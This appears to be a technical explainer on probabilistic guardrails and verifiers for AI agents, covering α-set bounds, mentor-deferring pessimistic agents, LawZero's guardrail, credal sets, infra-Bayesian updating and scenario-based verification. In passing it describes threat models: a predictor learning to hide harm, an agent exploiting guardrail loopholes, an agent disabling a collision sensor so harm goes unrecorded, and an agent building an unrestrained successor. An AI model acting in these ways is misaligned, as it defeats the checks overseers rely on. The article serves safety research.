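In another test, the agent chose actions uniformly at random, with no blocking and no explosions to end the game. For large α, the α-set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, these estimates were usually too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less. A guardrail can therefore overestimate harm in most cases and still approve many of the most dangerous actions.

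### How small does α have to be?

The hidden list in the game has ten entries, each a zero or a one, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models, each with a prior of 1/1,024. For 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At any α above 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing.

The definition of the α-set helps explain the underestimates. Before the first observation, all the models have equal weights, so the nth model in the ranking enters the set only if n is at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, the set contains ten of the 1,024 models, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. With α = 0.00005, it contains all of them, and the verifier starts with a full worst-case check.

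A small α also makes the verifier slow to drop a model. Once the true model has nearly all the weight, the verifier drops a rival only when it is about 20,000 times less likely than the true model. If the rival's predicted reward is off by one unit (the standard deviation of the noise), ruling it out takes about 20 informative observations on average, and the whole game lasts at most 25 actions. A guardrail with a valid 95% guarantee would therefore keep wrong models in its set for most of the game.

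Larger model classes need a smaller α, but the amount of data needed grows slowly. In the same example, doubling the number of models adds fewer than two observations. Even if the prior of the true model were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 145 informative observations would be enough. However, a model that differs from the truth only in what it predicts for an untried action keeps its weight relative to the truth until somebody tries that action. A rich enough model class will include models that predict disaster for almost anything new, and a small α keeps them in the set.

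### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), uses this aversion to novelty on purpose. Its agent ranks world models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. The agent explores very little, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe.

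To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors. It defers if the mentor would earn clearly more than the pessimistic policy in that world, or if every option has a worst-case reward of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

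Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, the model class contains a twin of the true model, identical until E happens and with zero reward forever afterwards. Data collected before E can't distinguish the twin from the truth, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If the agent's models cover a large enough share q of the posterior, the twin is probably always among them. Causing E then has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

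(1 − q) / (k · w),

where w is the prior of the true model and k is the twin's prior divided by w. With w = 0.001 and k = 0.1, keeping this probability below 5% requires models that cover 99.9995% of the posterior.

The theorem's main advantage is that the designers don't have to describe E in advance. They only have to trust that the mentor won't cause it and that the model class contains the twin. But the argument applies equally to harmless or beneficial events, so the agent avoids those too unless the mentor has caused them first. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar situations. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time.

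The α-set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which applied it to models of a human demonstrator instead of models of the world. The imitator picks each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives that action. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

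An experiment tested this in a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrators and α = 10⁻¹⁴. The imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which required a choice, it asked for help an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs. Such a small α was practical here because the same three clients kept coming back, so the imitator soon had informative data about every situation it would face.

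### Newer results on asking for help

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is similarly cautious without searching for the worst plausible model. The agent maximises an ordinary posterior average, but its prior allows for a penalty of −L, even though real rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose L is 999 and the agent assigns probability 0.002 to models in which the penalty applies from now on. The expected value is then at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1, and at −1 or below the agent hands control to a mentor. A large penalty therefore lets a model with little weight stop the agent, much as a small α does.

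They prove that if L is large enough, the agent never triggers a given kind of event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. Unlike the safety bound for the 2020 agent, theirs does not depend on the complexity of the true environment. They also show how quickly the agent catches up with its best mentor, whereas Cohen and Hutter proved only that the 2020 agent eventually does.

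The agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that it can't reach outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor without the same restraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a stricter target for such agents. Their total risk beyond the mentor's, not just the average per step, should approach zero as runs get longer. The paper measures success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, which is the product of the probabilities at each step. An agent whose risk exceeds its mentor's by only 0.001 per step would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within 10,000 steps.

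### From the theorem to a working guardrail

In the bandit and travel agency examples, a computer can list the models and score them exactly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* ends with open problems that must be solved to get from such examples to a practical guardrail. The first is to limit how far the bound overestimates harm, perhaps by having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. Another is to estimate the posterior efficiently, for which the researchers suggest training a neural network.

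Finding the α-set is much harder than estimating the posterior. Drawing models at random works poorly because a verifier would need about 60,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a model with a weight of 0.00005 at least once. The researchers propose training a system to search for models that are both plausible and dangerous. They also hope to find bounds that use partial explanations, since a complete model of the world would be too large to handle. People do something similar when they imagine what could go wrong without describing everything else.

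Recent tests suggest that learned predictors do worst on risky cases, which matter most for safety. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined seven models that predict the consequences of actions for agents based on large language models. Some had fairly high accuracy but recognised only a limited share of the risky cases. This can happen when risky cases are rare. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that approves everything is 95% accurate. Models that predicted the near future well also didn't always do so over longer periods. These systems don't search for the most cautious plausible model, but a learned version of that search could fail in the same ways.

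Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, the non-agentic predictor introduced earlier. Its *Research* describes a design in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator judges them. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it wants this system to examine the actions and history of other AI systems and block those likely to cause harm.

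The guardrail in LawZero's formal safety case uses the posterior average instead of the α-set. Its comparison with giving no answer makes sense only if not answering is safe. A robot that stops in the middle of an aisle may not be safe, and Bengio and colleagues note that such cases need a separate analysis.

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem addresses a different risk, that the predictor itself might learn to hide harm. They consider all the predictors that could result from random initialisation and group them by how well they fit the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and training can multiply this share by at most C, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require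 many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero has proposed experiments to test these assumptions.

This theorem covers neither errors caused by too little data or computation nor adversarial queries. An agent could therefore still exploit loopholes in the guardrail, as it could with a learned approximation of the α-set.

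An agent might also interfere with the records of harm. Suppose a sensor logs the warehouse robot's collisions. One model predicts when collisions occur, and another predicts when the sensor records them. As long as the sensor works, the two models fit the data equally well, so more data can't favour the first. The second model predicts no harm from disabling the sensor. If the first model counts tampering as harm, and α is small enough to keep that model in the set, the verifier can block the first attempt. But if the sensor fails anyway, the unrecorded collisions count as evidence against the first model even though it is correct, and the guarantee no longer applies to it.

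## What do credal sets add to a Bayesian posterior?

The posterior average needs an exact weight for every model, and a worst-case check uses no weights at all. A credal set lets engineers state as much about the weights as they know. Suppose the warehouse engineers can't agree that model C, the aisle at a change of shift, has a weight of 0.01. They agree only that its weight w lies between 0.002 and 0.10, and that the rest divides 10 to 1 between models A and B. The average probability of harm is then

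(1 − w) × 0.0018 + w × 0.2,

where 0.0018 is the average for A and B alone. The table compares this with the two earlier rules.

| What the engineers assume about C's weight | Lowest average | Highest average | Decision at a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | Permitted |
| Between 0.002 and 0.10 | 0.0022 | 0.0216 | Refused |
| Nothing, for any of the three models | 0.001 | 0.2 | Refused |

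*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) traces the name "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). An event's lower probability is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. A cautious verifier uses the upper probability of harm as λ. Because the average is linear in w, the verifier only has to check the two ends of the range.

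If the lower probability were above the limit of 0.02, the shortcut would fail whichever weights in the range people chose. Here the limit falls between the lower and upper probabilities, so better evidence about model C could change the decision. The shortcut would pass if the engineers could show that C's weight is below about 0.092. The decision still depends on a number that people have to choose, although a range is easier to defend than a single value.

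An upper probability of 0.0216 is still an average over models, so the real risk is still 0.2 if model C is true.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) derived a maximin rule for such sets from axioms about preferences. It picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. If utility depends only on whether harm occurs, this is the option with the smallest upper probability of harm. Suppose the robot could take a detour with a harm probability of 0.012 under every model. The shortcut has a lower posterior average probability of harm, 0.0038, but its upper probability is 0.0216, so the maximin rule picks the detour.

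The maximin rule also fits the choices many people make in Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on black has a lower probability of 0. A bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "red or yellow" has a lower probability of 1/3. Someone who follows the rule therefore prefers red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second.

### Updating a credal set

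The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it and collect the results. With equal priors for the three models, C had a posterior weight of 0.01 after updating on the robot's logs. If the engineers instead allow any prior for C between 0.09 and 0.85, with A and B equally likely, C's posterior weight after updating on the same logs ranges from 0.002 to 0.10.

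*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) applies this rule to a variant of a classic puzzle. A family has one human child, who is a boy with probability 1/2, and one child adopted from another planet, for whom nobody can assign this probability. Given that at least one is a boy, how likely is it that both are? The answer is 0 if the alien child is certainly a girl. If the alien child is certainly a boy, the observation gives no information about the human child, so the answer is 1/2. The updated interval is therefore [0, 1/2], which includes the textbook answer of 1/3 for two human children.

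If the set of priors is too wide at the start, the range of posteriors does not narrow, however much data comes in. Suppose the engineers allow every prior for C strictly between 0 and 1. C's weight can then still be anywhere between 0 and 1 after a million crossings, because some prior was always close enough to 1 to outweigh the data, and the upper probability of harm stays at 0.2. Other update rules try to avoid such problems. Alpha Cut, for example, drops any distribution that made the observed data much less likely than the best distribution did. *Ambiguity coherence and performance* (2025) finds that Alpha Cut escapes some of the main criticisms of the usual rule but has problems of its own, and that more promising alternatives exist.

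### Dilation

Evidence can also widen the interval, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called dilation. Suppose long records show that a worker is equally likely to be in the left or the right aisle. The robot has to drive down the left aisle, and if the worker is there, it would hit them with probability 0.03. The probability of harm is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, and the verifier permits the trip.

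A lamp at the junction shows which aisle the worker is in, but nobody knows how the electrician wired it. The engineers will say only that the probability q that green means "left" is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the lamp is green, the worker is on the left with probability

0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q.

If it is red, the probability is 1 − q.

| What the robot has seen | Probability that the worker is on the left | Upper probability of harm |
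|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Green lamp | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.027 |
| Red lamp | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.027 |

The verifier permits the trip if the robot keeps its camera off and refuses it if the robot looks, whichever colour it sees. Engineers who want the trip to go ahead would have a reason to cover the lamp. A verifier using a single prior can't behave this way, because the probability after looking, averaged over the two colours, always equals the probability before.

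Defenders of credal sets reply that the wider interval is accurate. The lamp may be strong evidence about where the worker is, but the engineers don't know which location green indicates. If they stayed at 0.5 after seeing green, they would be treating the lamp as irrelevant, which they have no grounds to do.

This explains the interval but doesn't remove the odd decision. Another reply is that engineers should evaluate the whole policy before the robot sees the lamp. The policy "drive down the left aisle whatever the lamp shows" has a harm probability of 0.015 for every value of q, so they can approve it and keep to it. Like the posterior average, this evaluation isn't enough if the specification limits the risk in the robot's actual situation. The relevant harm probability is then 0.027, because q may be 0.9 and the lamp may be green.

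### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism builds the second reply into the update rule. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this theory since 2020, mainly for agents that cannot model their whole environment. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, ordinary updating discards whatever would have happened if the observation had been different. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the expected value of those futures as a fixed number, called an offset.

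If the lamp is green, the remaining future contributes 0.5q × 0.03 = 0.015q to the probability of harm. The offset from the red lamp is 0.015(1 − q). Their sum is 0.015 for every q, so looking at the lamp no longer changes the decision. A rescaling step follows, but it doesn't affect which option ranks first. To apply the rule, the verifier must know what the robot would have done if the lamp had been red.

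The other main idea concerns what a hypothesis has to specify. The usual Bayesian guarantees rely on realizability, which means that the true world is among the hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives a probability for every observation. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this unrealistic for agents in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would be far too large for them to use. Other agents make the problem worse, because when two players each try to learn the other's strategy, a strategy that learns well may fall outside the class its opponent considers.

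An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified. For each action, it gives a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. Any distribution in the set may apply in each round, and which one applies may depend on what the agent did earlier. Appel and Kosoy's first example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the people around it may change their behaviour unpredictably.

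In the warehouse, a hypothesis might be only that the robot fails to stop in at most 10% of cases. This can be true even if people change their habits after seeing the robot, which models A, B and C all rule out. Realizability then requires only that some hypothesis in the class correctly constrains the environment, and several can do so at once. But the bound is weaker. This hypothesis alone gives λ = 0.1, because it doesn't rule out someone stepping out every time. Adding that people step out in at most 15% of cases, whatever the robot has done before, lowers λ to 0.015.

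### Regret bounds

If the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, it has to learn while acting. Regret measures how much reward it loses on the way:

regret = T × V − expected total reward over T rounds,

where V is the reward per round that the best action guarantees under the true hypothesis, with the environment choosing the worst distribution allowed. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T. The table leaves out logarithmic factors. A bandit is a repeated choice between actions in which the agent sees only the result of the action it took.

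| Source | Setting | Growth of regret | Proven to run in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | Bandits with linear constraints, model class of dimension Z | √T, with a factor of Z² | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | The same | √T, with a factor of Z | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Robust MDP with S states and A actions, in T episodes of H steps | H√(S³AT) | No |
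| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear bandits in which the actions and the outcomes each form a ball | √T | Yes |

Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm keeps an estimate of the average outcomes each action can have. It chooses the action with the best worst case under this estimate and repeats it. If the observed average falls too far outside the estimate, the algorithm enlarges the estimate and chooses again. Its regret over T rounds is about √T, compared with about T^(2/3) for a simpler version that repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

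All these bounds assume that some hypothesis in the class is true and that the agent can continue for many rounds even after a bad one. They limit total losses but don't certify the next action. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm starts with a small estimate and enlarges it when observations contradict it, so its early worst cases are too optimistic. This works well for exploration, but a verifier has to start with a set that is large enough.

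Aryal and colleagues tested a small infra-Bayesian agent on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was the 0.7 arm, but treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The Bayesian agents in the table also had a prior over whether the world was risky, and always chose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is relative to the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

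| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in a safe world, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent's regret of 39.6 means it chose that arm 99 times. The Bayesian also needed a very wrong prior to do badly. The trapped arm loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one, so a Bayesian who knows which arm gives more reward will avoid the trapped arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The implementation handles only small problems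 with finitely many outcomes, and the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Combining chance with Knightian choices

Engineers build large models from smaller parts, some of which will involve chance and others Knightian uncertainty. Combining the two is difficult. In the junction example from earlier, a crowd is in one of two aisles, and there is Knightian uncertainty about which. The robot tosses a fair coin to choose its aisle, and if it enters the crowded one, it hits someone with probability 0.1.

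If the crowd's location is settled first, the probability of harm is 0.05 wherever the crowd is. If the coin is flipped first, the usual method for combining credal sets lets the location depend on the flip, and the upper probability of harm rises to 0.1. Neither step uses the other's result, so a modeller would expect their order not to matter.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, trace the problem to two ordinary rules for rewriting programs, so it isn't limited to one bad method. The rules are that steps that don't use each other's results can be swapped, and that a step before an "if" can be moved into both branches. In the junction example, they turn "place the crowd, then toss the coin" into a program that tosses the coin first, then has the line "place the crowd" once under heads and once under tails. This program doesn't show whether the two lines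 refer to the same crowd. The rules therefore force a model with one Knightian choice to equal a model with two independent choices, even though the two models have different credal sets.

Liell-Cock and Staton give each Knightian choice a name. The upper probability is 0.05 if both lines use the same name, because the crowd is then in the same place in both branches, and 0.1 if the names differ. With names, both rewriting rules hold. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that their bounds are never looser than those of the usual method, and that any further simplification of the system would either treat different credal sets as equal or break one of the rules. In these terms, rectangularity gives every state-action pair its own name.

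Giving one crowd two names makes λ too high, which is safe, but giving two unrelated crowds the same name rules out some possibilities and can make λ too low. The programming language in Liell-Cock and Staton's 2026 paper guards against the second mistake by not letting programmers combine two parts that happen to use the same name unless they rename one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot needs two successful moves to cross a road, and each succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program calculates that the robot gets across with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81.

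### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded much of this work. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether another system's actions meet a safety specification. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), called for a modelling language that handles Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad" (a monad is a mathematical structure for chaining uncertain steps together). According to an appendix, this is because some spaces of possibilities that a safety argument must consider don't come with a probability measure, or even with an obvious way to define a uniform one.

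The appendix also lists questions from a December 2023 workshop, including whether variable names could remove the dependence on order. Liell-Cock and Staton's system does this for chance and Knightian choice, though the workshop participants also wanted to include processes that may never finish. Liell-Cock is a member of the University of Oxford's ARIA-funded project *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, and one of its first topics was bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour.

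The programme had also planned a machine-learning area, in which one organisation would adapt frontier AI models to write world models and verify other systems against them. In late 2025, ARIA stopped the selection for this area's main phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected, so they would probably gain many of these abilities without a dedicated team.

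Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director, and her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, cancels the machine-learning area and moves its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. The plan keeps the aim of one framework for both kinds of uncertainty and lists imprecise probability among the kinds of model the programme aims to reach. But the first applications are now in cybersecurity instead of areas such as power grids and supply chains. The programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight such projects, which share £22 million of the programme's £59 million budget. Proofs about software often need no probabilities, so these projects may provide little evidence about whether credal sets work for machines that operate among people.

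### Are credal sets too costly to compute with?

A verifier has to be able to calculate with its model, and calculating with credal sets can be hard. Liell-Cock and Staton note that finding exact lower and upper probabilities is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Their exact method tries every combination of extremes for the Knightian choices, so 20 choices require about a million calculations. Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to their efficient case make it NP-hard. For example, if the ball of outcomes is replaced with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis.

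Part of this computational difficulty isn't specific to credal sets, since exact calculation with ordinary probabilities is also #P-hard in large models. Kosoy and Pathak add that when no hypothesis is true, the usual alternative is to compete with the best strategy in some class without assuming anything about the environment, and that this is often even harder. Liell-Cock and Staton expect many models to have only a few Knightian choices, because each stands for a separate thing the engineers don't know.

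When there are too many choices to compute λ exactly, the verifier can approximate it, but the approximation must not be too low. Liell-Cock and Staton offer two faster methods. The first starts from middle values and gradually adjusts them towards the worst case. It may stop before reaching the maximum and give a λ that is too low, and in their timing test it stayed accurate only up to seven Knightian choices. The second carries a lower and an upper bound through the calculation in one pass. Its λ is never too low, but it doesn't track which choices are the same, so at the junction it would give 0.1 instead of 0.05.

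One set of values is enough to show that the harm probability can exceed the limit, but showing that no set of values makes it do so may take a very long proof. ARIA proposes letting AI systems search for the proof and having a small, trusted program check it. This saves the engineers work, but it doesn't help if every valid proof is too long to check. They would then have to use a larger, simpler credal set that has a short proof, and accept a higher λ.

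## What can be guaranteed from a finite sample of environments?

A manufacturer that sells the same robot to thousands of warehouses has thousands of true environments to consider. It can't inspect every site, but it can check the robot at a random sample of them. The scenario approach is a method for working out how far the results apply to the uninspected sites. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced it in 2006 for designing control systems, and Campi and Simone Garatti published the exact form of its main bound in 2008.

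A scenario is one environment drawn at random from the distribution of environments. Suppose the manufacturer draws 1,375 warehouses from its order book, measures how people and brakes behave in each, and calculates the probability of harm on the shortcut. The highest is 0.015. The manufacturer can then claim that at most 1% of the warehouses on the order book have a harm probability above 0.015. The chance of drawing a sample that makes this claim false is at most one in a million. Here λ is 0.015, ε is 0.01 and β is 10⁻⁶.

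### Why 1,375 warehouses?

Suppose 1% of the warehouses have slippery floors. One random draw misses them with probability 0.99, and N independent draws all miss them with probability 0.99ᴺ. This probability is 37% for 100 draws and about one in a million for 1,375.

The general argument is almost the same. Rank all the warehouses on the order book by their probability of harm and mark the worst share ε of them. If the sample includes a marked warehouse, λ is at least as high as the harm probability there, so only marked warehouses can exceed λ. The claim can therefore fail only if all N draws miss the marked group. To keep the chance of this at β or below, the manufacturer needs

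(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

The argument uses only the ranking of the harm probabilities, so it works for any distribution of them. Raising the confidence by lowering β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles N, from 688 to 1,375. Reducing ε to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many draws.

A larger sample lowers ε but tends to raise λ, since the worst of many warehouses is usually worse than the worst of a few. In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022) saw this in a model of a data transmission protocol. They drew 1,000 sets of parameters, recorded the highest result, and repeated this 10,000 times. When they drew 10,000 sets each time instead, the highest result was greater on average and varied less.

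### Choosing several numbers from one sample

In the warehouse example, the sample determines a single number, λ. Engineers can also use a sample to choose a list θ of d numbers, such as the settings of a controller. They look for the cheapest list that is acceptable in every sampled environment:

minimise a · θ, subject to f(θ, u) ≤ 0 for every sampled environment u.

Liu, Turrini and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models*, state the main condition. For every environment u, f must be a convex function of θ, and θ must come from a closed convex set. It follows that if two lists of settings are acceptable in an environment, every mixture of the two is acceptable there as well. The probability that more than a share ε of all environments would reject the chosen θ is then at most

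Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. This sum is a binomial tail, the chance of fewer than d successes in N trials that each succeed with probability ε. For d = 1, it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. The number of variables matters because, in a convex problem, at most d of the sampled environments determine the solution, and engineers could remove any of the others without changing it. When λ is the only variable, the worst warehouse determines the solution.

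Liu and colleagues use the bound to simplify harm calculations. In a Markov chain with unknown parameters, the probability of harm can be a ratio of polynomials of very high degree. They sample parameter values, compute the exact probability for each, and fit a simple polynomial to the results with the smallest possible error margin. The error is convex in the polynomial's coefficients, however complicated the original function is. Fitting a quadratic polynomial in two parameters involves seven variables, which are the six coefficients and the margin.

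| ε | β | Variables d | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻³ | 1 | 688 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1,375 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 7 | about 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | about 15,500 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | about 138,000 |

Without convexity, a finite sample may guarantee nothing about other environments, even if the controller has only one adjustable variable. A single number with enough decimal places can store a list of all the sampled warehouses, and a controller with that number could drive carefully at those sites and recklessly everywhere else. It would pass every check in the sample, so passing would give the engineers no evidence about any other site.

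### Discarding the worst samples

One exceptional warehouse can determine λ for the whole order book. Campi and Garatti later showed that engineers may discard some of the samples if they accept a larger ε. If they discard the k worst warehouses and λ is the only variable, ε is the solution of

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, for i from 0 to k.

With d variables, the sum runs to k + d − 1, and engineers multiply it by C(k + d − 1, k).

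Suppose another sample of 1,375 warehouses includes a few bad ones. The table shows what the manufacturer can claim with β = 10⁻⁶.

| Warehouses discarded | λ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.015 | 2.5% |

If the limit on harm is 0.02, discarding five warehouses brings λ below the limit but raises ε from 1.0% to 1.8%. The discarded warehouses are as dangerous as before. The manufacturer can disable the shortcut in those five, but it doesn't know which of the uninspected warehouses are like them.

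The manufacturer has to fix k before it sees the results, because trying every k and keeping the most attractive row gives it many chances to be wrong. If it wants to choose k afterward, it can divide β by N so that the bounds for all possible values of k hold at once. With five warehouses discarded, this raises ε from 1.8% to just under 2.5%.

### Parametric MDPs with random parameters

Badings and colleagues apply these bounds to parametric MDPs. They add a probability distribution over the unknown parameters and call the result an uncertain parametric MDP. Engineers don't need to know this distribution as long as they can draw independent samples from it, for instance from historical weather records.

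Each draw fixes all the parameters, which gives an ordinary MDP. A model checker, a program that verifies such models, then finds the best result any policy can achieve in that MDP. After N draws, engineers can proceed in two ways.

If they haven't fixed a limit, they can take the worst of the N results as the limit. With confidence 1 − β, the share of environments in which some policy meets this limit is at least

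β^(1/N).

This is the one-variable bound again, solved for 1 − ε. At 90% confidence, it gives 0.794 for 10 samples and 0.977 for 100.

If the specification already fixes the limit, some samples may fail it. When k of them fail, the share of environments that meet the limit is at least t, where t solves

Σ C(N, i) · (1 − t)ⁱ · tᴺ⁻ⁱ = β/N, for i from 0 to k.

This second theorem corrects an error in an earlier version of the work. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020, treated the number of failing samples as if the researchers had chosen it in advance. But they learn that number from the sample, so the corrected proof divides β by N to cover every possible value.

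If the limit is fixed in advance, the division makes the guarantee weaker than necessary. Each sampled environment either passes or fails, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the exact method from the braking tests applies. With 2 failures in 10 samples, the theorem gives a 90% confidence lower bound of 0.388 on the probability that a new environment passes, while the exact method gives 0.55. With 20 failures in 100 samples, the bounds are 0.654 and 0.74.

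The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has, because each sampled environment contributes one number, its best achievable result, and the proof relies only on comparing these numbers. The computing time for each sample can still grow with the model. For 1,000 samples, Badings and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds on a protocol model with 1,304 states and 157 seconds on a circuit model with 865,592 states. The time also depends on the model's structure, since a model with more than 8 million states took only 0.2 seconds.

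The circuit benchmark also shows that slightly weakening a claim can greatly increase confidence in it. With 25,000 samples of a smaller version, the researchers could claim with 97.5% confidence that at least 73.3% of parameter values violate the specification. Lowering the bound to 73.27% raised the confidence to 99.99%.

Their test with the most parameters models a drone carrying a load across a valley with obstacles. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters, which describe how the weather affects the drone in different parts of the valley and how the weather may change during the day. A day counts as suitable for flying if some policy reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9. The researchers drew 5,000 sets of weather conditions for each of three wind patterns. They also bounded the share of unsuitable days, which gives an upper limit on the share of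 suitable ones. Each bound in the table holds with 99.99% confidence.

| Wind pattern | Suitable days, at least | Suitable days, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Northward push twice as likely | 77.0% | 83.2% |
| Westward push twice as likely | 76.8% | 83.1% |

A complete run took 9.5 minutes on average. Each draw fixes the weather for the whole model, so the samples keep the links between states that a rectangular set would lose.

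### A safe policy for each environment, or one for all?

The drone result means that a suitable policy exists on at least 90.6% of days, though it may be a different policy each day. Badings and colleagues assume that the operators observe the day's weather and choose a policy for it before the drone takes off. Without that information, the operators have no guarantee for any particular policy.

The difference is large at the junction from earlier, where the robot can't see which of two aisles is crowded. In every warehouse, the policy of entering the empty aisle has no risk, so checking the best policy in each of 1,375 sampled warehouses would give λ = 0. But a robot that chooses an aisle by tossing a coin has a harm probability of 0.05 in all of them.

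A verifier that receives one finished policy needs the stronger claim that this policy is safe in nearly all environments. The one-variable bound supports this claim if the engineers fix the policy before drawing the environments, then compute its probability of harm in each one. They can't reuse the environments in which they trained the policy, because it may have adapted to them, as the controller with the stored list did. The bound for several variables usually doesn't help, because the probability of harm is generally not a convex function of the policy's settings.

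### When the sampled environments are themselves uncertain

So far, we have assumed that drawing an environment reveals all its transition probabilities. A real drone operator can only fly on a given day and record what happens. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) gives a guarantee for a single policy in this case by combining sampled environments with interval MDPs learned from data.

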